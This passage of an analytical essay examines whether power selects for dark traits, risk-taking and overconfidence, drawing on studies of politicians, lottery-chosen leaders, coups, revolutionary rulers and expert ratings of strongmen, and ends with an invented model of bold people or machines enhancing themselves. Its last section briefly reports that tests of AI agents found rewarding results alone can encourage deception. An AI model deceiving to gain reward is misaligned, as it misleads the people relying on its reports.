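### Dark traits and politics

In politics, dark traits may matter most at the stage where people decide whether to compete. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which all four dark traits, especially narcissism and psychopathy, were associated with a stronger desire for power. It also cites Charles O'Reilly and Jeffrey Pfeffer (2021), who found that narcissists were more willing to engage in organisational politics and thought themselves better at it. In the example of the law students, the desire for office alone made members of one group six times as likely to become legislators. Dark traits could become more common among politicians in the same way, even if voters were indifferent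 to them.

Direct measurements of politicians are scarce. Psychologists have found that people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others, and call what the traits have in common the Dark Factor. Jürgen Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments a six-question test of the Dark Factor. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a scale from 1 to 5.

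This gap looks very large. If answers had an SD of 0.6 points, for illustration, the gap would be about 1 SD. A correlation of 0.16 could produce a gap that large only if candidates were rarer than one person in a billion. So either politics attracts people with dark traits far more strongly than student discussion groups do, or students are a poor comparison. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the gap, because candidates and students differ in age and often in the proportion of men, who tend to score higher on dark traits. Comparing candidates with party members of the same age and sex who never stood for office would be much more informative.

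The essay also reports a meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues (2021), which estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults are psychopaths, compared with 12.9 per cent in samples of managers, executives and certain other professionals. If psychopathy follows a bell curve, the averages of the two groups would differ by nearly 0.6 SD. But when the researchers counted only studies that used a standard clinical checklist, the general population figure fell to 1.2 per cent, so the choice of test changed the estimate by a larger factor than the choice of group did. Critics of the checklist think it overemphasises criminal behaviour, which would make it miss successful psychopaths.

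### Whether powerful people are more malevolent

*What is malevolence?* uses this evidence to argue that people in power are substantially more likely than average to behave malevolently. It defines malevolence as "a tendency to disvalue (or to fail to value) others' well-being", and treats it as a matter of degree. It argues that more malevolent people want power more and feel less bound by ordinary morality in pursuing it, and that some are also charming or good at long-term planning. According to the essay, these advantages are likely to grow in unstable times, and autocracies may select for malevolence much more strongly than the democracies where most of the research takes place.

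One objection is that people would notice such traits and refuse to support anyone who had them. According to the essay, however, dark traits are hard to detect, people often hide them, and narcissists can be especially likeable at first. The meta-analysis on narcissism partly supports both sides, since narcissists' advantage was largest among people who had just met and smaller among those who knew each other better. But few voters get to know a candidate as well as a colleague would.

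Strong moral convictions don't rule out dark traits. The essay points out that Stalin probably had pronounced dark traits and repeatedly risked his life for communism. A narcissist may sincerely believe that only he can save the world and that his opponents deserve to be crushed.

Part of the argument holds even if power does not select for any trait. About 3 per cent of people who take the Dark Factor test online score as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one. If we filled the world's ten most important posts with test-takers chosen at random, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one of them scored this high. They are not a representative sample, and a high score on an anonymous questionnaire does not mean that a person will do great harm. Still, ordinary rates of malevolence would be enough to cause concern where a few people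 can do great damage.

The claim that the powerful are substantially worse than average depends on the correlations, which for ordinary leaders are too small to support it. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3 per cent of the population who score highest on dark traits would make up 4.3 per cent of the most powerful tenth. A company with 100 managers would have about four such people among them instead of three.

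### Why weak correlations can matter at the top

The same correlation has a larger effect when power is rarer. The next table illustrates this by extending the calculation to the top thousandth and the top millionth of a population. Its figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the trait and the total of everything that brings power both follow bell curves, with the same correlation at every level.

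| Correlation between trait and power | Share of top tenth | Share of top thousandth | Share of top millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.10 | 4.3% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| 0.16 | 5.3% | 8.7% | 13.5% |

*Each figure is the share of that powerful group who belong to the highest-scoring 3 per cent of the population on the trait.*

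Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 for narcissism, which explains less than 3 per cent of the variation in who gains power. With that correlation, the most powerful millionth of people would still be 0.8 SD more narcissistic than the public on average. Most of them would not be extreme narcissists, but the most narcissistic 3 per cent of people would make up more than 13 per cent of the group, four and a half times their share of the population.

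This also limits what we can conclude from the studies of disagreeable students. The data in the first study were compatible with values from −0.04 to 0.14. If we treat those numbers as correlations, the most disagreeable 3 per cent of people could hold anywhere from 2 to 12 per cent of the highest posts. A study of several hundred graduates can rule out a large advantage for disagreeable people in ordinary careers, but it can't show whether they are rarer or much more common at the very top than in the general population.

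The assumption that the correlation stays the same could fail in either direction. Extreme narcissists may alienate so many people that they rarely reach the top. In the first study, the estimates did curve slightly downwards for very disagreeable people, though not by enough to exclude chance. But people who hide their dark traits well probably also hide them in questionnaires, so if they rise furthest, surveys will understate the link between dark traits and power. Because this possibility is hard to test, it justifies wider uncertainty but doesn't justify assuming the worst.

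Small correlations matter even more when several people hold great power and any one of them could cause a disaster. With ten people from the top millionth, the chance that at least one belongs to the darkest 3 per cent is 26 per cent if there is no correlation, and 57 per cent if the correlation is 0.1. With a correlation of −0.05, it falls to about 15 per cent. Even a slight improvement in how organisations screen their leaders could therefore be quite valuable.

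These figures still imply that power selects more strongly for intelligence than for any dark trait. At a correlation of 0.27, the most intelligent 3 per cent of people would hold about 29 per cent of the highest posts, roughly twice the share held by the most narcissistic 3 per cent. Ambition probably also has a stronger effect than narcissism, but nobody has measured the two in the same people and on the same terms. The figure of 0.8 SD for desire for office compares politicians with their professional peers rather than with the public.

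## Experiments on choosing leaders and on giving people power

Researchers can assign power at random, though not ambition or narcissism. If they draw lots to decide who leads a group, leaders and followers differ only by chance, so any later difference in their behaviour comes from leading. Researchers can also vary how leaders are chosen and compare the results. Such experiments suggest that groups give status to confident people whether or not the confidence is justified. They are less convincing on whether power makes people reckless, or whether choosing leaders by lottery makes them behave better.

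### Leaders chosen by contest or by lottery

Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020), put 864 students from two Zurich universities into groups of six and gave them 30 general knowledge questions under time pressure. In 48 groups the highest scorer became leader. In another 48 a lottery picked the leader from all six members, and in the last 48 the lottery picked from the three highest scorers. This mixed method copies a rule the University of Basel adopted in 1718, when powerful families were interfering in the choice of professors. If there were more than three suitable candidates, three groups of electors each nominated one, and a lottery chose one of the nominees.

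Each leader then chose one of four ways to pay the group, in units worth about 11 US cents.

| Leader receives | Each of five followers receives | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | 210 | 1,260 |
| 220 | 190 | 1,170 |
| 270 | 130 | 920 |
| 370 | 10 | 420 |

Greed in this game reduced the group's total earnings. A leader who took 370 instead of 210 gained about $18, while the followers lost about $110 in total.

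Berger and colleagues define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people for their own benefit. They counted leaders as overconfident if they overestimated their test score, and as abusing power if they took 270 or 370. The next table gives the results. Its figures for other leaders, who judged their scores correctly or too low, are the totals minus the overconfident leaders.

| How the group got its leader | Leaders' average score | Overconfident leaders who abused power | Other leaders who did | All leaders who did |
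|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 15.5 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | 12.1 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 11.8 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Overconfident leaders abused power 39 per cent of the time after winning outright, but only 12 per cent after a lottery among the top three. Berger and colleagues think that winning a contest confirms overconfident people's belief that they are exceptional, while a lottery reminds them that they were lucky. To check whether the winners might have earned the right to take more, the researchers described the contest and its results to a separate group of students. Only 7 per cent thought that the leader should take 270 or more.

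But the mixed lottery hardly reduced abuse overall. Overconfident leaders behaved better under it and the others behaved worse, so the number of leaders who took a large share fell only from 15 to 13. When the highest scorer led, the average group received 83 per cent of the most it could have earned, compared with 84 per cent after the mixed lottery. Berger and colleagues say that their theory does not cover leaders who underrate themselves, but the followers of those leaders lost money too.

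Another problem is that participants estimated their scores after learning whether they were leaders, so the method of selection could affect who counted as overconfident. Suppose a woman answered 14 questions correctly and would have guessed 13. On hearing that she came first in her group, she might raise her guess to 16, which would make her overconfident. The overconfident leaders in the three conditions may therefore have been different kinds of people, even though the experimenters assigned the groups at random.

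The mixed lottery also chose less able leaders, who answered 3.4 fewer questions than the contest winners, or about 0.75 SD. Part of that gap was due to chance differences in who joined which group. With six candidates whose abilities follow a bell curve, drawing from the top three instead of taking the best lowers the leader's ability by 0.56 SD on average. With a thousand candidates, the loss falls to roughly a quarter of an SD, because the top three are much closer in ability. In the mathematical model that accompanies the experiment, a suitable mixture of contest and lottery always beats a contest alone, but the model assumes that any use of a lottery completely removes the temptation that winning creates, which is a stronger effect than the experiment supports.

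Leaders' earlier behaviour predicted abuse better than the method of choosing them did. Before the test, participants had said whether they would return half of their money to a partner who had trusted them with his. With the other measures held equal, leaders who would have kept it all had about ten times the odds of later taking a large share. Leaders who rated themselves more willing to take risks also took more, and each extra point on the 0 to 10 scale used in German surveys was associated with nearly double the odds of abuse. Taking the money involved no risk to the leader, so this may mean that people who call themselves bold also feel less bound by what others expect. If the result held among politicians, the German legislators' high ratings would be more worrying than their willingness to risk their careers suggests, but one sample of 144 student leaders is too little to establish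 that.

The experiment measured how leaders behaved after selection, not which people sought or won power. Everyone had to take the test, and nobody could campaign or bluff. Berger and colleagues accept that contests may also bring too many overconfident people into powerful posts, but say their design could not test this. A companion experiment on the decision to compete, *Focal random selection closes the gender gap in competitiveness* (Berger, Osterloh and Rost, 2020), found that a lottery among preselected candidates made women as willing to compete as men. A lottery may therefore affect who enters a contest as well as who is finally chosen.

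### Whether groups do better under random leaders

An older set of experiments measured how well groups performed rather than how leaders divided money. In *Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (1998), Alexander Haslam and colleagues gave small groups a survival exercise, in which members imagine being stranded and agree on which items would be most useful. Groups with randomly selected leaders did better than groups whose leaders were chosen systematically. In a second experiment, groups with randomly selected leaders also did better than groups with no appointed leader, and their members stuck more closely to the group's decision. When the researchers asked other people to predict the results, most expected the opposite.

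The details of the methods affect what we can conclude. Roberto (2011), in *How You Select the Leader Matters*, reports that the formal method relied on members' ratings of themselves. This may favour people who think they lead well over people who actually do. The random method chose leaders by alphabetical order of surname, according to *When random selection of leaders enhance group performance, what can we learn*. That is close enough to random for most purposes, and members could easily see that the leader had done nothing to earn the post.

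Haslam and colleagues suggest that leaders who come through a selection process assert their superiority, which weakens members' sense of belonging to one group. This resembles Berger and colleagues' explanation for hubris. But the self-rating method could also have picked worse leaders, and the experiments don't show which explanation is right. To test this, an experimenter could choose every leader by lot and tell half of them that they had won on merit. The two halves would otherwise differ only by chance, so any difference in results would come from their belief that they had won on merit.

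Even if groups with randomly chosen leaders do better in a survival exercise, the same may not be true of governments. The exercise mostly requires a group to pool what its members know, so a leader who talks less may help. A prime minister also has to choose between experts who disagree, negotiate with opponents and act quickly. These tasks depend more on the leader's own ability, so choosing a leader at random would be a bigger disadvantage.

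### Confidence and status

Real groups rarely choose leaders by lot, so it matters which traits they reward when they choose. In experiments that Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy published in 2012, highly confident people gained more status in their groups whether or not their ability justified the confidence. Group members could not see ability directly, so they relied on signs of it, and overconfident people gave the same signs as competent people.

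This selects for overconfidence in a different way from the contest models, because here an overconfident person gains by convincing other people.

The 2012 experiments took place in settings where members were unlikely to discover anyone's real ability. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore therefore examined how groups react when they do discover it, in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (2013). Group members who learned that someone had overrated himself continued to view him positively. Overconfidence therefore brought a benefit at first and no matching penalty later.

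That result should not reassure anyone who relies on voters to punish misplaced confidence. However, the mistakes in these experiments did little harm. Participants learned that a teammate had overestimated his score on a task, whereas voters may lose their jobs because a minister's confident forecast was wrong. The experiments show that people tolerate overconfidence, but not whether they would still tolerate it after it had seriously harmed them.

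### Dominant leaders in hard times

The kind of leader a group wants also depends on its circumstances. Psychologists distinguish between gaining rank by dominance, when others fear or give way to a person, and by prestige, when others admire a person's skill and want to learn from them. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) argue in *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader* that economic uncertainty makes people feel they have lost control of their lives, and that people support dominant leaders to regain that control.

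Most of their evidence comes from surveys, not experiments. On the day of the last presidential debate of 2016, they asked 750 Americans whether they would vote for Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or neither. Other participants had rated Trump as more dominant than Clinton and less prestigious. People in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to prefer Trump to Clinton, even after the researchers adjusted for respondents' politics and income. In a second survey, they asked 1,403 Americans to describe the local leader they wanted. People in worse-off areas wanted a somewhat more dominant and somewhat less prestigious leader.

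The third study used answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries. Where unemployment had risen, more people favoured "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". Feeling a lack of control accounted for part of the connection. The researchers also manipulated people's sense of control in a smaller experiment, and report that the results supported the same explanation.

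In the first survey, hardship was almost as strong a predictor of preferring neither candidate (coefficient 4.27) as of preferring Trump (4.51). People in struggling areas may therefore have been turning away from Clinton, whose party held the presidency, rather than towards a dominant leader. In the international survey, wanting a leader who can ignore parliament is as much a view about constitutions as about personality.

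Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, reanalysed the election data and part of the international data. Economic uncertainty and conflict between groups predicted a preference for prestigious leaders as well as for dominant ones. Political ideology predicted the choice between Trump and Clinton better than economic uncertainty did. People also tended to regard leaders on their own side as prestigious and those on the other side as dominant, so a voter who seems to be choosing a dominant leader may think she is choosing an admirable one.

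This reanalysis seriously weakens the claim that recessions bring dominant leaders to power, but it does less to weaken the narrower idea that threats from other groups make people value toughness. Kakkar and Sivanathan describe an earlier experiment in which researchers transferred the distinctive features of George W. Bush and John Kerry to a neutral face. Participants preferred the more masculine face, based on Bush, as a wartime leader and the face based on Kerry as a peacetime leader. This method removes the candidates' parties and records, which confound the election surveys, but the experiment had only 57 participants. The Japanese experiment on risk-takers found a similar reversal between competition and cooperation. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) likewise report that people in modern societies generally prefer prestige, but that dominance gains support under threat.

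Jiménez and colleagues also question whether the distinction applies to elections, because a dominant person takes rank by force or fear, while voters give power freely. A leader may also be admired at home for threatening outsiders. Rulers who seize power with soldiers are clearer cases of dominance than any candidate in these studies.

### Whether power makes people take risks

Giving people power could make them bolder. In 2006 Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky reported several studies in which people who felt powerful, or had been prompted to think about power, judged risks more optimistically and were more willing to take them. If power does have this effect, and contests for it favor people who take risks, the winners would take even more risks once in office.

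The evidence that feeling powerful makes people take more risks depends on how researchers create the feeling. Some ask participants to recall a time when they controlled another person, and others have them hold an expansive posture. The posture experiments have replicated poorly. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported in 2010 that two such poses, held for a minute each, made people more willing to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much larger sample in 2015. Their participants felt more powerful after the poses but did not take more risks. Carney later said she no longer believed in the effect.

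This failure shows that feeling powerful need not change how people behave, though it does not refute Anderson and Galinsky, who used other methods. It is also a reason to prefer experiments that give participants something real to control. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015), who designed the game that Berger and colleagues adapted, randomly varied how many followers a leader had and how many options the leader had for dividing the money. Leaders with more power took more for themselves at the group's expense.

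Opportunity is a simpler explanation for that result than a change of character. A leader with more followers can take more from them, and a leader with more options has more tempting ones. Someone who was already selfish as a follower may only get the chance to act on it as a leader. In the Zurich experiment, the link between keeping a trusting partner's money and later abusing power supports this explanation. Checks on what leaders can do would therefore help prevent opportunism even if power changed nobody's character.

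Close elections can test the effect of holding office. Candidates who narrowly win should closely resemble those who narrowly lose, so chance largely decides which of them gets power. Daniel Enemark, Clark Gibson and colleagues (2016) had Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election play games that measured whether they returned favours. Holding office made politicians more likely to do so. This does not mean that office improved them, since returning favours can support bribery as well as honest cooperation, but it shows that office can change behaviour and that the change need not be towards selfishness.

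The Zambian games measured reciprocity rather than risk-taking. The German household panel is more relevant to risk. In that panel, people's willingness to take risks rose before they became leaders and fell once they held the post, which is the reverse of what the laboratory theory predicts. Leadership was not randomly assigned, and most of the leaders had modest authority, but the panel followed the same people through real promotions.

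### From students to career politicians

The largest bribe in the Zurich experiment was worth $18, and a leader held power for only one decision. A head of government has far more to gain, but also a reputation to protect, staff who object and opponents who investigate. These differences could make heads of government behave worse or better than the participants did, so we can't assume that the rate of abuse among overconfident winners, 39 per cent, would be the same in office.

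The difference between student participants and real leaders is harder to deal with. Students who sign up for a paid experiment have not spent twenty years seeking leadership positions. Berger and colleagues point to research in which chief executives were more narcissistic than students, and suggest that lotteries could help more among real leaders. But lotteries could also help less, because someone who has won every contest since university may regard a draw among three finalists as a formality and believe they reached the final on merit. The other finalists would have come through the same contests, so a lottery at the end would leave most of the earlier selection for ambition and boldness in place.

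The finding that confidence wins status applies best outside the experiments, because voters and investors often judge people they hardly know on tasks they can't assess, as members of a new group do. The results on narcissism fit this pattern, since narcissists had the largest advantage among people who had just met. We can't learn from the experiments how much confidence still helps among finalists for high office, nearly all of whom have learned to sound sure of themselves.

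## The record of rulers who took power by force

An officer who leads a coup risks his life for control of a country, while the students in the Zurich experiment had only a few dollars at stake. Rulers who took power by force should therefore have been selected much more strongly for ambition and risk tolerance than elected politicians. Leaders who came to power through revolution start more international conflicts than other leaders, but it is less clear how much of this comes from their character, and how much from the upheaval around them or the lack of anyone able to stop them.

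### The price of failure

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempted coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010. In 227 of them, about half, the plotters held power for at least a week, which Powell and Thyne counted as success.

Failed plotters typically face prison, exile or execution, and successful ones remain in danger. Archigos, a dataset by Hein Goemans, Kristian Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza (2009), records how national leaders entered and left office and what happened to them afterwards. Most leaders who lost office by force soon ended up dead, in prison or in exile, while few who left by the normal rules did. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* quotes the political scientist McLauchlin, who cites evidence that personalist rulers, whose regimes revolve around one person, are more likely than others to lose power violently.

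An invented example shows how this should affect who tries. A colonel and a parliamentary candidate each have an even chance of winning power. If the candidate loses, her life will be 90 per cent as good as it is now. If the colonel loses, he will be shot. If neither minds risk in itself, the candidate should stand if she values power at more than 1.1 times her present life, but the colonel should act only if he values it at more than twice his. If he dislikes risk, he would have to value power even more.

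But suppose the president is about to purge the army, and the colonel has a 50% chance of being shot if he does nothing. A coup then makes sense even if he values power only slightly more than his present life. Some coups may therefore bring frightened men to power rather than unusually ambitious ones.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh found that coups by top commanders succeed more often than coups by junior officers. A general who waits for a good opportunity may run much less risk than a captain who does not, so success could depend more on rank and judgement than on daring. Data on coups usefully include failures, but nobody has measured the personalities of the plotters who failed.

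### Revolutionary leaders and conflict

Researchers know more about revolutionaries. *Measuring Revolution* (Colgan 2012) introduced a dataset of revolutionary governments and leaders from 1945 to 2004. Revolutionary leaders tended to be younger than other leaders, stay in office longer and get into more international conflicts. Because a revolution transforms a country's institutions as well as replacing its ruler, the comparison group includes officers who replaced a president but left the institutions unchanged. The gap between revolutionaries and leaders who took office peacefully may therefore be larger than the one Colgan found.

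Between 1946 and 2001, revolutionary regimes were more likely than other governments to start conflicts, whether or not they depended on oil exports, according to a New Security Beat (2013) review of Colgan's book *Petro-Aggression*.

In a 2013 article in *World Politics*, Colgan argues that revolutions select for ambitious and risk-tolerant people. Someone who hates risk is unlikely to join a movement that could get him killed, and someone content with the existing order has no reason to overthrow it. Once in office, people with these traits may also be more willing to gamble on changing the order abroad.

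Both groups in the comparison hold the highest office in their countries, so having power can't explain the difference between them. Age might explain some of it, since the revolutionaries were younger. It would also be circular to infer leaders' risk tolerance from the conflicts they start and then use it to explain those conflicts, so Colgan's account needs evidence of their character from before they took office, or at least from other behaviour.

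*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* finds that, from 1955 to 2004, revolutionary leaders were more likely than other leaders to begin genocide or politicide (the mass killing of people for their politics) against their own citizens. It attributes this partly to risk tolerance, but also to ideology, a belief that violence works, and the disciplined, loyal organisations that revolutionaries build while fighting for power. An equally ruthless ruler without such an organisation might be unable to carry out a mass killing, so character does not fully explain even this difference.

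### Whether upheaval explains the wars

Revolutions could cause wars even if they brought ordinary people to power. Stephen Walt argues in *Revolution and War* (1992) that they do so by changing how dangerous states appear to one another. A revolution alters the balance of power and makes it harder to judge. The new government and its neighbours exaggerate each other's hostility. Each also exaggerates its own vulnerability and its opponent's, so attacking can seem urgent and likely to succeed.

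The Iran–Iraq War shows why it matters who starts a conflict. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, a year after the Iranian revolution. A study that counted only involvement in wars would treat this one as evidence about Iran's new leaders, although Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, ordered the invasion. The finding that revolutionary regimes instigate more conflicts avoids this problem. But it does not refute Walt, because a frightened revolutionary government may attack first.

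The timing of the wars is a better test. If upheaval causes them, the danger should fade as neighbours learn what the new government is like, but if the leader's character causes them, the danger should last while he is in office and diminish when he leaves. Research on other consequences of revolution has found both patterns. Revolutionary events reduce economic growth only briefly, while revolutionary leaders have a long-term effect on whether other countries impose sanctions. But sanctions are imperfect evidence of character, because foreign governments may punish a leader for his ideology even if he takes few risks.

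*The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders* (Van Orden, 2019) offers another explanation, that identity and emotion lead revolutionaries to take big risks. Van Orden examined four cases and found strong support in two. If he is right, a leader might risk a war over something central to his revolution but be careful about everything else. Such a leader would look risk-tolerant in data on wars even if he generally had little taste for risk.

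### Whether lack of restraint matters more

A leader's character should matter most when nobody can overrule or remove him. Colgan and Weeks (2015) tested this in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* by comparing revolutions that produced different kinds of government. Some produced personalist dictatorships, which lack institutions strong enough to constrain or punish the leader. Others produced other governments, such as rule by a party whose senior members can restrain him. The revolutions that produced personalist dictatorships were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict.

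This result counts against the idea that a revolutionary's character produces the same behaviour under any institutions. Upheaval alone cannot easily explain it either, because all the countries compared had been through a revolution, although some revolutions may have alarmed neighbours more than others.

In a 2012 study of authoritarian regimes, Jessica Weeks found that personalist dictators were more likely to start conflicts than civilian leaders whom a party could hold to account. This doesn't establish that character matters, since unconstrained rulers might start more conflicts whatever their character. To isolate the effect of coming to power by revolution, we have to compare personalist dictators who did so with those who did not.

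In an invented example, rulers start the following numbers of conflicts per 100 years in office.

| | Strong institutions | Personalist dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Other rulers | 2 | 4 |
| Revolutionary rulers | 3 | 8 |

Each row shows the effect of restraint, and each column shows the effect of a revolutionary leader. In this example, replacing an ordinary ruler with a revolutionary adds one conflict per century where institutions are strong and four where they are weak. This is the pattern to expect if Colgan and Weeks are right that revolutions bring risk-tolerant leaders to power and that personalist dictatorship then frees them to act.

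Even real data in this form would not completely separate the effects of a ruler's character from the effects of restraint, because rulers help decide how much restraint they face. An ambitious revolutionary may be more likely than a less ambitious one to abolish the committee that could remove him. Some of the apparent effect of weak institutions would then come from the ambition that weakened them. The most useful evidence on whether institutions matter would come from differences in restraint that the leader did not cause, such as those due to the strength of the revolutionary party before he led it.

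### What leaders did before taking office

Evidence from before a leader takes office avoids some of these problems. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis argue that leaders' military, family and working lives before office shape their tolerance for risk and conflict. Institutions and the international system still limit what leaders can do, but who gets the job matters within those limits.

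Horowitz and Stam studied more than 2,500 national leaders from 1875 to 2004. In a 2014 article, they reported that the leaders most likely to start wars and lesser military disputes were former rebels and those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat.

The result for rebels supports Colgan. Upheaval is a less likely explanation for this result, because a former rebel can take office peacefully decades later. Nelson Mandela, for example, helped found an armed movement in 1961 and became president of South Africa through an election in 1994. But many other rebels took power directly by revolution or civil war, so upheaval may still explain part of the result.

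The result for soldiers shows that having faced danger does not necessarily make people more willing to expose others to it. Leaders who had been soldiers but never fought were among the most likely to start conflicts, even though combat veterans had faced more danger. Combat may teach people how much harm war does. Many soldiers also did not choose whether to fight, so their experience is weaker evidence about their taste for risk than a rebel's decision to take up arms.

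Horowitz, Stam and Ellis emphasise how experience shapes people, while Colgan emphasises which people a revolution brings to power. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a rebel's biography, because violent people may join rebellions, but years of fighting may also convince a peaceful person that force works.

Jeff Carter and Charles Smith combined information on leaders' backgrounds, politics and psychology into a single measure of willingness to use force. The most hawkish leaders are about twice as likely as the most dovish to start an international conflict, with a chance of about 6 per cent compared with 3. That is a large relative difference for such a serious outcome, but it compares the two extremes, and even the most hawkish leaders usually do not start a conflict.

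### Personality ratings of elected strongmen

Rulers rarely agree to take personality tests, so for *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) had more than 1,800 scholars rate the personalities of 157 candidates from 81 elections held between 2016 and 2019. They compared 14 leaders whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Narendra Modi, with the other 143 candidates.

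The study tests whether 14 leaders with autocratic reputations seem to have distinctive personalities. All were elected, so it is not direct evidence about rulers who took power by force. Scores in the table run from 0 to 4.

| Trait | 14 strongmen | 143 other candidates | 59 right-wing candidates among the others | Gap from all others (SDs) | Gap from right-wing others (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
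| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 2.05 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The gaps, measured in standard deviations (SD), are recalculated from the paper's test statistics. Nai and Toros report smaller gaps, such as 0.67 SD for psychopathy, because they used an approximation meant for groups of equal size.

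The strongmen also scored about 0.9 SD lower in agreeableness. These differences are large, and they don't depend on Trump alone. He had the highest narcissism score of all 157 candidates, but without him the strongmen's average would fall only from 3.39 to 3.35.

Experts may, however, have inferred a leader's personality from the conduct it is supposed to explain. If a president boasts about killings by his police, an expert will probably rate him as callous. He may well be callous, but the rating adds no independent evidence about why he permitted the killings. A tactician who only pretends to be ruthless would receive a similar score.

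The experts' politics could also have affected their ratings. On average, they placed themselves slightly left of centre, and about a third to two-fifths of the gap in each dark trait disappears when the strongmen are compared only with other right-wing candidates. Nai and Toros argue that we should not overestimate this bias, because undergraduates rated selected politicians much as the experts did and media descriptions often matched the ratings. But experts, students and journalists could have agreed because they had seen the same public image.

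The ratings may not distinguish the traits well. On average, about six experts rated each candidate, using only two statements per trait. A single dimension, running from agreeable, conscientious and calm to dark, accounted for 53 per cent of the variation across all eight traits. These qualities may occur together in politicians, or the experts may have rated leaders they admired more favourably on every trait than leaders they disliked.

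The 14 strongmen Nai and Toros chose had all gained national power, but the comparison group included both winners and losers, so some of the differences could be between successful and unsuccessful candidates. The study also has no ratings of risk tolerance or intelligence, so it can't show whether strongmen differ more in one than in the other.

### Rulers who became cautious

Some rulers who took enormous risks to gain power avoided such risks once they had it. Francisco Franco won power in the Spanish Civil War, and he ranks among highly hawkish leaders such as Hitler and Mussolini on Carter and Smith's measure. But he kept Spain officially out of the Second World War, although he sent volunteers to fight the Soviet Union. He ruled until his death in 1975. Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana in 1979 and again in 1981, then won two elections and left office in 2001 when his final term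 ended.

These cases show that rulers who seize power violently do not always keep taking large risks, but not that the men themselves had changed. Spain was poor and exhausted after its civil war, so Franco had good reason to avoid another war even if he still liked risk. Muammar Gaddafi, who took power in Libya in 1969, agreed to give up his weapons of mass destruction programmes only in 2003, after years of sanctions. Outside pressure may explain his caution better than his security in power does.

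Revolutionaries also differ in what they want. *Strategic acquiescence* (2026) points out that all revolutionaries try to remake their own countries, but only some seek change beyond them. A leader may therefore take great risks at home and few abroad without having become more cautious. Data on wars would miss the risks he imposes on his own citizens.

None of these studies counts how many rulers became cautious once secure. Averages for revolutionary leaders don't show how many did, because the same average could come from a few who started many conflicts or from many who started one each. Counting them would require comparing each ruler's behaviour before and after his position became secure.

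Such a count would also have to allow for rulers who lost power early. Suppose that 50 reckless and 50 cautious rulers seize power, and that each year 10 per cent of the reckless and 5 per cent of the cautious lose it. After 20 years, about 6 reckless and 18 cautious rulers would remain, so three-quarters of the survivors would be cautious even though no ruler had become more cautious. Idi Amin, who took power in Uganda in 1971, is the kind of ruler who would be missing from the survivors. His army invaded Tanzania in 1978, and Tanzanian forces and Ugandan exiles drove him from power the next year.

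Data on national leaders from 1919 to 1992 suggest that this kind of attrition occurs, since international crises made leaders more likely to lose office. In the same data, leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if security generally made rulers cautious.

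## Self-enhancement by people and machines

If reckless rulers lose power sooner than cautious ones, caution becomes more common among those who remain. Repeated self-enhancement can instead make recklessness more common among the most powerful, because each successful gamble builds on the last. A few bold people or machines could overtake everyone else even if most of the bold failed. How likely this is depends on how often the gambles fail, how quickly others can copy the successes, and how high ability can rise. Tests of AI agents suggest that rewarding results alone can encourage deception, though the agents that behaved worst did not always earn the most.

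### How repeated enhancement favours the bold

In this invented example, 1,000 actors, who may be people or machines, start with equal ability. Ability here means how much an actor can get done, since doubling an IQ has no clear meaning. Ten bold actors double their ability each round, but each time they have a 10 per cent chance of a failure that ends their run. The other 990 are cautious and gain 20 per cent a round without risk.

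After ten rounds, a bold actor that survives has 1,024 times its starting ability, while a cautious actor has about 6 times. Each bold actor has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten rounds, but the chance that at least one of the ten bold actors does is about 99 per cent.

In this example, bold actors fall from 1 per cent of the original group to about 0.35 per cent of the survivors. But the most able actors are all bold, and together they have about 37 per cent of all ability. After two more rounds they would have more than half.

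Starting ability matters much less than boldness. A cautious actor who started with five times everyone else's ability would finish at 31. A cautious actor would need to start with about 165 times everyone else's ability to match a bold survivor.

Here the bold also do better on average, whereas in the variance argument their results were only more spread out. If a successful gamble raised ability by a third instead of doubling it, gambling and caution would produce equally good results on average. A bold survivor would still finish with an ability of about 18, nearly three times that of a cautious actor.

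So far the bold have risked only themselves. If one failure in a hundred harmed everyone, the chance of a general disaster within ten rounds would be about 6 per cent. The bold would then be reckless, because the cautious never agreed to that risk.

### When caution wins

The next table changes the failure rate and keeps the other assumptions. The last column again assumes that one failure in a hundred harms everyone.

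| Failure rate per round | A given bold actor survives ten rounds | At least one of the ten survives | General disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
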